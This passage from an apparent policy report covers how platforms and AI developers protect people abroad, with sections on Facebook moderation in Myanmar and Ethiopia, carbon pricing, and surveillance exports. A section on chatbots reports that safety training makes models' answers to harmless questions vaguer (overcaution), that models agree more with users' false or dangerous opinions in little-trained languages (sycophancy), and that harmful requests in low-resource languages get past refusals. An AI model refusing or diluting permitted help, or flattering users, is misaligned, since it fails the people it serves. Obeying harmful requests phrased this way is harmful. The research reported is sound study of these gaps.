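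The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on ballots because it compares whole states, and Brazil has fewer than thirty. States with many machines in 1998 may also have differed in other ways. *Lecture 8 Voting III*, a set of teaching slides, explains how Fujiwara used timing to address this. If the machines were responsible, states where most voters used them in 1998 should have changed their policies more between 1994 and 1998, and the other states should have caught up by 2002, after everyone had the machines. A steady trend that favoured one group of states would not reverse in this way.

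Both voting studies examine how governments respond to their own citizens, and no one has run a similar experiment on a company. They support the idea that a host state will do more about AI harms if the people harmed can vote there, provided the state has enough leverage over the company. The Brazilian case also suggests that it matters whether poor and less educated people can use their rights. A complaint form available only in English is of little use to someone who reads only Amharic, just as the ballot was to Brazilians who couldn't fill it in. Translating the form would be cheap, though complaints put much less pressure on a company than votes put on a government.

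### Counting climate damage at home and abroad

The US government has had to state how much weight it gives to people in other countries when estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. A mayor or a company never has to state the weight it gives to outsiders. The reporter Friedman writes that the Obama administration, which counted damage worldwide, put the cost at $42 a ton. The first Trump administration counted mainly damage within the United States and lowered it to less than $5. The Biden administration returned to worldwide damage and raised it to $190. A rule that costs industry $20 for each ton it prevents would easily justify its cost at $42 or $190, but not at $5.

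The change in whose losses count doesn't explain all of these differences. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* notes that the Obama administration also departed from the 3 and 7 percent discount rates in the 2003 Circular A-4. At 3 percent, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $23 today, and at 7 percent as about $3. The Biden figure is more than four times Obama's even though both count the whole world. Dividing 5 by 42 therefore doesn't give the weight on foreigners.

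The Obama administration counted harm worldwide because carbon dioxide affects the whole world wherever it comes from. A selfish argument for doing so is that other countries' emissions harm Americans, and the United States is in a better position to ask those countries to count that harm if it counts the harm American emissions do to them. The case for counting only domestic harm is that American agencies work for Americans, who pay for the rules. This is the view in the 2003 circular.

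Current policy goes further than counting only domestic damage. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law requires it, according to Argus Media. Most analyses will therefore give no monetary value to climate damage, even when it happens to Americans. Where the law does require agencies to use the measure, they should do the minimum and count only domestic effects if they can. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) cites an executive order that criticises the calculation for "a poor basis in empirical science" and for having no foundation in legislation.

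The Environmental Protection Agency has already worked this way. In June 2025 it proposed repealing carbon limits on power plants without putting a price on the climate damage, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025). In February 2026 it published the repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles. The agency's analysis left out the climate effects of scrapping the vehicle rules, according to E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*, whereas the first Trump administration had at least applied its own, much lower price for climate damage. The agency mainly argues that it has no authority to regulate these emissions. Adler (2026), in *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society*, disputes this and argues that the rules would prevent climate damage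 worth far more than the rules cost. California and several environmental groups planned to challenge the repeal in court, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action* (2026).

Carbon limits are a shared safeguard because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a limit in Ohio also protects people in Bangladesh. In the chatbot example, shared safeguards kept foreign harm low even when that harm was given zero weight, but that example assumed equal harm at home and abroad. If most of the harm is abroad, as with carbon, ignoring foreign harm removes most of the reason to pay for the safeguard.

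Regulators have no comparable price for a chatbot's wrong diagnosis in Kenya, so they can leave it out without having to defend a number.

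## Moderation and model safety in low-resource languages

Facebook applies one set of rules worldwide, but enforcing them in Amharic takes reviewers and software that can handle Amharic. A platform can pay for these in one language and not in another, so moderation is largely a separable safeguard. The evidence on moderation is unusually good because a Facebook employee leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act has since forced large platforms to publish how many reviewers they have for each official EU language.

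### What moderation needs in every language

Moderation begins with a written policy. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a program called a classifier then estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the program removes the post or shows it to fewer people. Other posts go to human reviewers, starting with the most dangerous and the fastest-spreading. Reviewers also check posts that users have reported.

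Each step can fail if the company hasn't paid to support the language. People can't appeal to rules they can't read, and Media Matters found that as late as September 2021 Facebook hadn't translated its rules into the languages of Ethiopia. People also can't report a post through a menu they don't understand. In January 2021 Facebook had translated only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan into Pashto, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. CBS News reported an internal researcher's estimate that the company caught less than 1 percent of the hate speech Afghan users posted.

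The classifier learns from reviewers' past decisions. If a language has no reviewers, the company has no labelled examples to train a classifier to find the posts that reviewers ought to see. Getting started is therefore slow. An internal Facebook note said it typically took a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement for a priority country.

A lack of user reports can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Facebook received few reports from Ethiopian users, and its staff blamed confusing reporting tools, weak support for local languages and users' inexperience, according to the AI Incident Database.

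Moderators can enforce some rules with much less knowledge of a post's language. A reviewer can recognise nudity whatever the caption says, and Meta has about 4,600 reviewers who handle such posts from anywhere. Software alone made 94 percent of Facebook's removals for nudity and sexual activity in the EU in the first half of 2025, but only 49 percent of those for hateful conduct and 11 percent of those for violence and incitement. Even in well-resourced European languages, Facebook relied mostly on people to remove incitement.

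### How companies divide the work

At the end of 2019, Facebook ranked countries by how much protection they would get around elections, according to documents that former product manager Frances Haugen leaked to American regulators and Congress (Platformer, *The tier list*). Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, with somewhat less protection, followed by 22 countries without war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would act on election posts only if a moderator escalated them.

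India's and Brazil's places in the top tier suggest that Facebook wasn't ranking countries by revenue alone. Its director of human rights policy, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that the company weighed the scale and severity of possible harm, as UN principles recommend. But despite India's high rank, Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. According to an internal study of anti-Muslim posts in India, this meant "much of this content is never flagged or actioned".

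Facebook's spending on fighting misinformation went overwhelmingly to the United States, its home country. The American share of this work was 84 percent, according to a 2020 summary reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). In another document, cited by TIME, the United States received 87 percent of the time budgeted for classifying misinformation, though North America had only 10 percent of daily users. That is about sixty times as much time per user as everyone else got. The American work took 2.8 million hours in 2020, according to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021). The bitter U.S. presidential election that year probably widened the gap, and misinformation is only one part of moderation.

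Users in richer countries are worth more to advertisers. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook earned about $54 per user in the United States and Canada, $17 in Europe, $4 in Asia and the Pacific, and $3 elsewhere. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, argues that platforms neglect markets they consider marginal to their profits. But revenue per user differs by at most nineteen to one, so it can't fully explain a difference of sixty to one. American politicians and journalists could also punish Facebook for misinformation at home, and Facebook's moderation tools already worked best in English.

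The documents also contain direct evidence of cost pressure. In May 2019 a manager wrote that Facebook was running over its budget for outside reviewers and would have to cut capacity. The company planned to make hate speech harder to report and to close some reports automatically, including reports on posts few people had seen.

The EU figures are more recent and more precise. The table uses Meta's numbers for the first half of 2025. The reviewer counts include Instagram as well as Facebook, but the user counts are for Facebook only, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

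| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main EU country | Reviewers per million users | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 19 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 42.9 million | 14 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 | 9.7% |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 | 6.8% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5 | 8.0% |
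| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | – | 24.7% |

Latvia and Lithuania fit the prediction that small markets get less protection per person, but Croatia doesn't. Users in all three countries live outside Meta's home state, but they have a regulator that can fine the company. Nearly every official EU language has at least one reviewer, though Irish has none. The EU rules don't require a count of reviewers for Amharic or Burmese.

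Other platforms leave larger gaps. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared reviewer numbers with the amount of content in each language. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7 to 9 percent as many reviewers per post as English. X had about as many reviewers for Italian as for Bulgarian, though Italian posts were 78 times as common. About 16 million of its EU users lived in countries where it had no reviewer for the national language. YouTube, by contrast, gave most EU languages more reviewers per video than English. Since X and YouTube face the same EU law, the difference must come partly from the companies.

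*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that Twitter's staff could review only about 1 percent of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25 percent in German. Reviewing 80 percent of hateful tweets across eight languages would cost about 16.6 percent of the company's annual revenue. Preventing 80 percent of people's exposure to them would cost about 7.9 percent, because reviewers could start with the most-viewed posts. Britain's Online Safety Act caps fines at 10 percent of revenue, so even the largest fine would cost less than reviewing 80 percent of hateful tweets.

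### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Nationalists had been using Facebook against them for years. Some posts falsely claimed that mosques were stockpiling weapons. In 2018 Reuters found others that compared Rohingya to dogs and maggots or called for their extermination.

Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese, though millions of people in Myanmar were joining the platform and many of them used it as their main source of news.

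A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and that its response had been slow and ineffective. The platform had "turned into a beast", according to UN criticism that year quoted in Mackintosh's CNN report, *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia*. The consultancy BSR, which Facebook hired to examine its effect on human rights in Myanmar, agreed that people had used the site to incite violence offline. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted the hatred and so contributed substantially to the atrocities.

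Facebook acknowledged that it hadn't done enough, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to activists in Myanmar. By the end of 2018 it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It could have afforded this large increase years earlier, but the increase came after most of the refugees had fled. An internal audit in June 2020 still found "significant gaps" in Facebook's coverage of Myanmar, and the company had no classifier for misinformation there. Some of the refugees later sued the company in the United States.

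### Ethiopia

The same audit named Ethiopia, where civil war between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front broke out that November. Facebook ranked Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk of conflict but had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's most widely spoken languages.

In March 2021 an internal Facebook team reported that accounts linked to Fano, an ethnic Amhara militia, were using the platform to "seed calls for violence", recruit fighters and raise money. The team recommended taking the network down. It also described a network of Oromo emigrants, mostly in Egypt, that Facebook had removed. One of that network's posts showed what looked like a petrol bomb, with the words "Burn the whole country down".

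Few people were checking posts in Ethiopian languages. Facebook had opened its first African review centre in 2019 and said it would employ 100 people to cover the whole continent, according to Media Matters. The company also paid outside fact-checkers, and Mackintosh counted six in Ethiopia. One, who worked for the news agency AFP, could at first see only English-language posts in Facebook's tool. The tool added Amharic in May 2021, and the number of claims reaching the fact-checker each day rose sharply.

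Volunteers tried to fill the gap by collecting dangerous posts in spreadsheets and sending them to Facebook. Berhan Taye, an analyst who worked with them, said that many of the posts stayed up, including calls to exterminate ethnic groups, and that the company sometimes asked activists to translate the posts for it. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports similar complaints from members of Facebook's own "trusted partner" programme. When one partner reported a problem, staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

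In October 2021, Facebook users began to attack Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in posts that alleged he had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Some commenters urged others to act quickly and complained that the posts only warned him. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him dead. His son told Amnesty International (2023) that the posts were "a death sentence for my father", and is now suing Meta in Kenya.

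Amnesty International concluded that Meta's failures contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. It found that the company responded slowly to reports and refused to remove some of the posts, even though its staff had warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough". Amnesty dates this warning to 2020, before the worst of the war, while CNN found the same words in the March 2021 report.

When the leaked documents became public in October 2021, Facebook said it had added capacity to review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also said it had made posts easier to report and its rules available in Amharic and, more recently, Oromo. Facebook said it acted against abuse abroad "with the same intensity" as in the United States, but it would not tell Mackintosh how many people were reviewing Ethiopian posts, so outsiders could not check this. The Nairobi centre's contractor,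 Sama, stopped moderating for Facebook in March 2023, amid labour claims by its moderators.

### Whether poor moderation caused the violence

The evidence that Facebook neglected these languages is strong, since much of it comes from the company's own staff, but it is much harder to tell how many people died as a result. The UN mission on Myanmar called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company couldn't provide data for the country. In Ethiopia, the *Mail & Guardian* found no evidence of a direct causal link between the posts it examined and a massacre, according to Legalbrief's *Facebook aware of inflammatory Ethiopian posts*.

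Both countries had armies, militias and leaders who could organise killings without Facebook. Ethiopia's prime minister called the Tigrayan forces "weeds" and "cancer" in a Facebook post, but a head of government has other ways to reach the public. Meareg's case is more persuasive than most because the posts named one person and the killing followed within weeks. Even so, it doesn't prove that the killers had read the posts or that they wouldn't have acted without them. A better test would compare similar towns where people saw different amounts of this material, but it would require data held by Facebook.

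Changing how Facebook ranks posts might have been a better remedy than adding reviewers. Haugen thought Facebook was inflaming ethnic conflict by promoting the posts that provoke the most reactions. A ranking change would be a shared safeguard, since it would work in languages that nobody at the company can read, but it could also reduce how much time Americans spend on the site. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts in Ethiopia because it wanted to protect its engagement figures.

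Facebook believed there was a serious risk of violence in Ethiopia and still provided less protection there than in the United States. This supports the case for a weak incentive even without proof that the posts caused deaths. The platform also failed American users, as misinformation overwhelmed staff before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but those users had tools that Ethiopians lacked.

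### Removing too much

A platform can also harm people by deleting things they have a right to say. According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), automated systems often misclassify harmless posts in the languages of the Global South, even as they miss dangerous ones. Software that can't tell a threat from a joke in Tamil, for example, will make both errors, and fixing it costs the company money.

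Translating posts into English for review introduces errors. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people judged whether the same posts, shown in Mandarin and in English translation, broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers rated the harmfulness of the translated posts differently than native Mandarin speakers did.

In the EU, the share of automated removals that Facebook later reversed ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The rate for English was 10.7 percent, lower than for German or Spanish. As Meta points out, this is only a rough measure of errors, because some mistakes are never discovered. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that users don't appeal.

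EU users have a legal right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million of them in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users elsewhere may have only the appeals a company chooses to offer. When Meta set out to reduce wrongful removals in 2025, it first reported on its progress in the United States. It did not publish global data on these mistakes until the third quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

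### Why refusal training transfers poorly

Chatbots have a similar language gap, though no reviewer reads their answers before users do. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests by giving them examples and rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. Most of this training data is in English. In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded against GPT-4 79 percent of the time in low-resource languages, compared with under 15 percent in high-resource ones. Researchers still find the gap in newer models and have begun to explain it.

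A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over harmful English prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and get the direction in which harmfulness shifts the numbers. Call this r(English). The same calculation in Hausa gives r(Hausa). Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in the other language:

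retained signal = [r(English) · r(Hausa)] / [r(English) · r(English)]

The dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. A value of 100 percent means harmful Hausa prompts move the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move it in that direction, and a negative value means they move it in the opposite direction.

The retained signal was below 10 percent for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in every model, except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. It was less than 1 percent for Hausa in Qwen 2.5 and minus 7 percent for Amharic in Llama. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave much the same results as literal translations. The models were small, however, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Oppong and colleagues also looked only at these internal signals,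 so the study doesn't show how often the models would have given harmful answers.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource languages, and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages such as Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba. In the low-resource languages, Gemma still refused 70 percent of harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 29 percent.

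Aziz and colleagues took the direction in the models' internal representations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and found that it also separated them fairly well in the other languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, often too low to trigger a refusal.

Both studies found a weaker signal, but they differ on how much is left. A small signal can still separate two groups if it is consistent, which may explain part of the difference. The negative values that Oppong and colleagues found are harder to explain this way. The studies used different prompts and model layers, and one took its direction from English alone while the other combined ten languages.

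The problem costs less to fix if a model already recognises harm in a low-resource language but fails to refuse. Aziz and colleagues adjusted models without retraining them, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. This widened the gap between how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. If so few examples can do that much, cost is a poor excuse for leaving these languages out. A model that doesn't recognise the harm would need more data and more help from native speakers.

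### What users of other languages get

Safety training can also make answers less useful, and more so in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four larger open models with versions that lacked the safety behaviour. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more for non-English users than for English users, and in many cases it also protected non-English users less.

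The safer model often gave a vaguer or less complete answer instead of refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Even Chinese speakers, who got nearly as much protection as English speakers, lost more helpfulness in most of the models. The other languages were Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, all much better resourced than Twi or Hausa. The loss could be worse for Twi, or it could be small because the safety training hardly works in that language.

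Models are also more likely to agree with a user's false or dangerous opinions in languages with little training data. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between an agreeable reply and a safer one in 38 languages. The models chose the agreeable reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. They chose it no less often when the subject was illegal activities or drugs than when it was harmless.

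Targeted training can close much of this gap. Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, was no more agreeable in the low-resource languages tested, such as Hindi and Tamil, than in high-resource ones. But it had the largest gap of all six models in languages nearly absent from its training. Sarvam-M's developer has commercial reasons to serve Indian languages, while speakers of Lao or Burmese mostly depend on foreign companies.

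Safeguards that developers add to a finished chatbot can also vary by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested how often Microsoft's Copilot applied its restrictions on election questions. Copilot applied them most consistently in English and only 28 percent of the time in Dutch. In Dutch, it restricted 45 percent of questions about American elections but 25 percent of those about EU elections. Across all languages, the rates for the two elections differed by only 2 percentage points, so the Dutch gap isn't evidence of a general preference for American voters. The Dutch results do suggest that a large company's safeguards can be inconsistent even in a rich country's language.

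None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) comes closest, having tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. Refusals fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. But the study used only 14 prompts per language, and two flaws could have exaggerated the gap. The English prompts were blunt, while the others used stories or cultural references. The scoring program also searched mainly for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer.

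Newer models may well do better because they understand more languages, but the smoke-alarm result suggests that better understanding alone doesn't guarantee refusal. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap persists and that African languages have fewer safety tests than those of other multilingual regions. Without a good test in Igala, for example, a developer can't easily tell whether its latest model is safe in that language.

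### Whether cheaper AI will close the gap

Large platforms are replacing human reviewers with AI. Social Media Today reports that Meta had about 7,700 EU moderators in its March 2026 figures and about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that the number of TikTok's EU moderators fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, and that its software made 94.1 percent of removals without human review.

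In principle this should help small languages most. In the earlier chatbot example, with a fixed cost of $30 million, the company would protect a language only if it expected to bear almost 60 percent of the harm. If AI cut the fixed cost to $5 million, that threshold would fall to about 24 percent. A language with a weight of 0.1 would still get no protection, but the company might protect even that language if AI also made each further improvement much cheaper.

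There is little evidence that AI is improving Meta's moderation in low-resource languages. Meta's early tests found that its new systems detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and cut errors by more than 60 percent, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. But sexual solicitation may be easier to recognise across languages than ethnic incitement, and these results don't show how the systems perform in a language such as Oromo. Meta's employees have complained that its AI misreads nuance outside English. Meta could settle the question by publishing error rates by language worldwide, as it already does for the EU.

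Translation looks more promising. Lemofouet and colleagues review one study which found that translating posts into English before checking them for toxicity worked better than a multilingual classifier in most low-resource languages. A platform could do this cheaply in dozens of languages at once. But translation can remove slang and coded insults, and other studies in the review favour local data. In Singapore, a small classifier built around the country's mix of languages beat commercial moderation services, and its developers found that crudely translated training data made it worse.

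Local developers can do some of this work themselves. But Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its existing safeguards, even when the new material is harmless. An African company that adapts an American model to Twi may therefore have to repeat part of the safety work that the original developer did in English.

Companies have a selfish reason to fix the most dangerous of these gaps. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison in Hausa, someone could use the answer against people in the developer's own country, so closing the gap also protects people who can vote and sue there. Companies don't have this incentive when the harm stays local. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an OpenAI model telling Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Few Americans will come across those products, and a safety team in California may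 not know they exist.

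## The trade in surveillance technology

Facebook's moderation failed Ethiopians because it worked badly in their languages, but surveillance technology can harm people even when it works well, since the customer is often a government that wants to find its critics. Researchers know fairly well who sells this technology to whom, but they know much less about how police use it.

### What governments buy

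A "safe city" is a network of street cameras that police watch live from a control room. African governments typically buy 2,000 to 5,000 cameras at a time, according to ADF Magazine. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes packages that use AI to recognise faces and number plates. No police force has enough officers to watch 5,000 screens, but facial recognition software can compare each passing face with an identity register and pick out one person.

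Internet monitoring relies less on AI. Telecoms companies install "middleboxes", machines that inspect the data passing through a network and can block particular websites. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports that researchers have found middleboxes made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 72 countries, and that at least 18 of those countries have used them for censorship. Encryption hides the content of many messages from middleboxes, but spyware can still read them because it runs on the target's own phone, where the messages are readable.

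The seller's country often finances the purchase. In an example from Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), China Eximbank, a state bank, lends a government $250 million on easy terms. The government has to spend it on cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision and a control centre that Huawei or its rival ZTE builds and services. Carter and Carter estimate that Huawei's prices are up to 30 percent below competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies and cheap loans.

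Some sellers also help run the equipment. In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, the country's leading opposition politician. According to press reports that Carter and Carter cite, Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them read Wine's encrypted messages and track his location.

Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built camera networks, according to a 2026 study from the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network. The largest known totals are over $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya, according to an interview with the study's co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi, in CIVICUS's *AI* (2026). Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person. African governments also buy surveillance technology from other countries. Five were spending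 at least $1 billion a year on digital surveillance from American, British, Chinese, EU and Israeli companies, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023).

### Counting the deals

The most complete count of international sales is in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. It covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. The economists began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found that 313 of them described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in that report, and did the same for companies on a financial database's list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. Software extracted the buyer,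 seller and year from each source, and a person checked the result.

China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States came second with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

China is a large exporter of many goods, so Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in 16 categories of goods associated with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether any trade took place. After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, they found that China was no more likely than other exporters to sell these other goods to a given country. China's lead over other exporters in the likelihood of trade was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other goods.

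Beraja and colleagues trace part of this advantage to Chinese police contracts, which gave companies money as well as surveillance video to train their software on. Companies that won these contracts became more likely to export.

China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable mature democracy, though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. China's exports of the other frontier goods showed no such pattern, and neither did American exports of surveillance AI.

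The raw averages show how much of the trade involves neither country.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Beraja and colleagues then tested whether governments buy more surveillance AI when unrest rises, using a database of news reports on protests, threats and political violence. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) made a purchase from China in the same year about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely. Unrest didn't lead mature democracies to buy more surveillance AI from China, or autocracies to buy more from the United States.

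Purchases had not been rising in the years before the unrest, which makes it more likely that governments bought the technology because of the unrest. If purchases had been rising, a longer trend might have caused both, such as a government gradually tightening control and provoking its citizens. Something that happened in the same year could still have caused both, such as a stolen election that led to protests and brought in a harsher interior minister. The data are yearly, so they also can't show whether the protest or the purchase came first within the year. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, so the cameras may have been one part of a wider crackdown.

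Counting announced deals also gives a bridge's security system the same weight as a nationwide camera network. The economists knew the value of only about 5 percent of the deals. Among those, the typical Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, compared with $21.5 million for the typical contract from elsewhere. Some of the technology may never have been installed, and some had ordinary uses, such as helping Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets.

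The available data omit secret deals. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, compares three published counts of countries with Chinese surveillance technology, which range from 18 to 43 to 52. In its 2018 annual report, Huawei claimed more than 100 countries for its safe city products alone. Huawei had a commercial reason to report a high number, but the outside counts probably missed a lot. Because American companies might have been especially quiet about sales to autocracies, Beraja and colleagues excluded the United States and repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world. The results were very similar.

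### What changes after installation

Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used countries that hadn't received one to predict how repression would have developed without it. They then compared the prediction with country experts' ratings of four kinds of digital repression.

In autocracies, website blocking, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose after the projects by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect.

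They think the difference comes from courts, a free press and active civil society groups. Their main example is Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects. Its president quietly created an office that collected citizens' confidential data, and in 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices. The president soon closed the new office. But elections alone may not be enough. In Zambia, security forces under an elected president used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' messages.

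Experts might assume that repression has increased when they see a Chinese company at work. Carter and Carter checked for this bias by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, which had no similar effect on the ratings. A second set of ratings, from the advocacy group Freedom House, gave much the same results. The larger limitation for AI is that 90 percent of the spending went to communications projects. Many of these supplied telecoms networks, so the study is better evidence about control of the internet than about facial recognition.

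Some researchers are less worried. Gagliardone (2020) found that more Chinese financing for communications in Africa had not led to more authoritarianism, though there had been abuses where regulation was weak. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), used data on protests and surveillance exports to argue that other scholars substantially overstate China's export of digital repression. These findings conflict with Carter and Carter's less than they seem to, because most Chinese financing doesn't pay for surveillance, and an average across all recipients can hide an effect that occurs only in autocracies.

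Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more AI from China during unrest. Of the 21 countries that bought the most at such times, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. The economists don't claim that the technology caused this. A ruler determined to stay in power might both buy the technology and rig elections.

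Sellers promise that cameras will reduce crime. Wakabi told CIVICUS that there was no compelling evidence of this in any of the eleven African countries. But the study didn't compare crime before and after installation, so some networks may have reduced crime without anyone proving it. Greitens found that high-crime countries are more likely to adopt Chinese systems, so comparing countries with and without cameras would be misleading. A better test would compare crime across districts of one city that got cameras at different times, but these governments would have to release the police records.

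### When the customer does the harm

A surveillance company whose customer is the host state has no fine to fear there, and the weight w may even be negative. Suppose a new feature helps police find more dissidents, does those dissidents $10 million of harm, and earns the company an extra $1 million from the government. The company then gains ten cents for each dollar of harm, so w is −0.1. If it spent money to make the product less harmful, it would lose business.

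The host state can't represent the victims either. If American politicians ask whether a sale hurts people in Uganda, the Ugandan government will answer, and it wanted the sale. It may also speak for many citizens who want safer streets, because cameras that can find an opposition organiser can also find a stolen car. This makes it harder for outsiders to object to the whole system.

People often can't object because they don't know what their government has bought. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and the telecoms company to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. None of the eleven countries in the 2026 study offers adequate redress to people wronged by smart surveillance. Wakabi says Uganda and Zimbabwe use the systems to identify protesters and track them after the protests end. Mozambique has reportedly put smart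 cameras in areas where the opposition is strong.

Western companies also sell to governments with weak safeguards. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes two systems the country uses to monitor its people. With one, an official can enter a phone number to intercept its calls and text messages and see its location and the websites its owner visits. Amnesty says the authorities can use this system to spy on more than four million people at any time. The German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion supplied most of the technology. The other system is a national firewall that blocks websites and the private networks people use to get around censorship.

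A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that officials questioned people he had contacted after he published a story about corruption, and that he now goes months without speaking to his family. Journalists can publicise abuses to readers in other countries, including those where the sellers are based and where governments might act. Surveillance that frightens journalists therefore weakens one of the few forms of pressure on the sellers. Amnesty wrote to 20 companies about its findings, and only two answered its questions.

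### Whether another seller would step in

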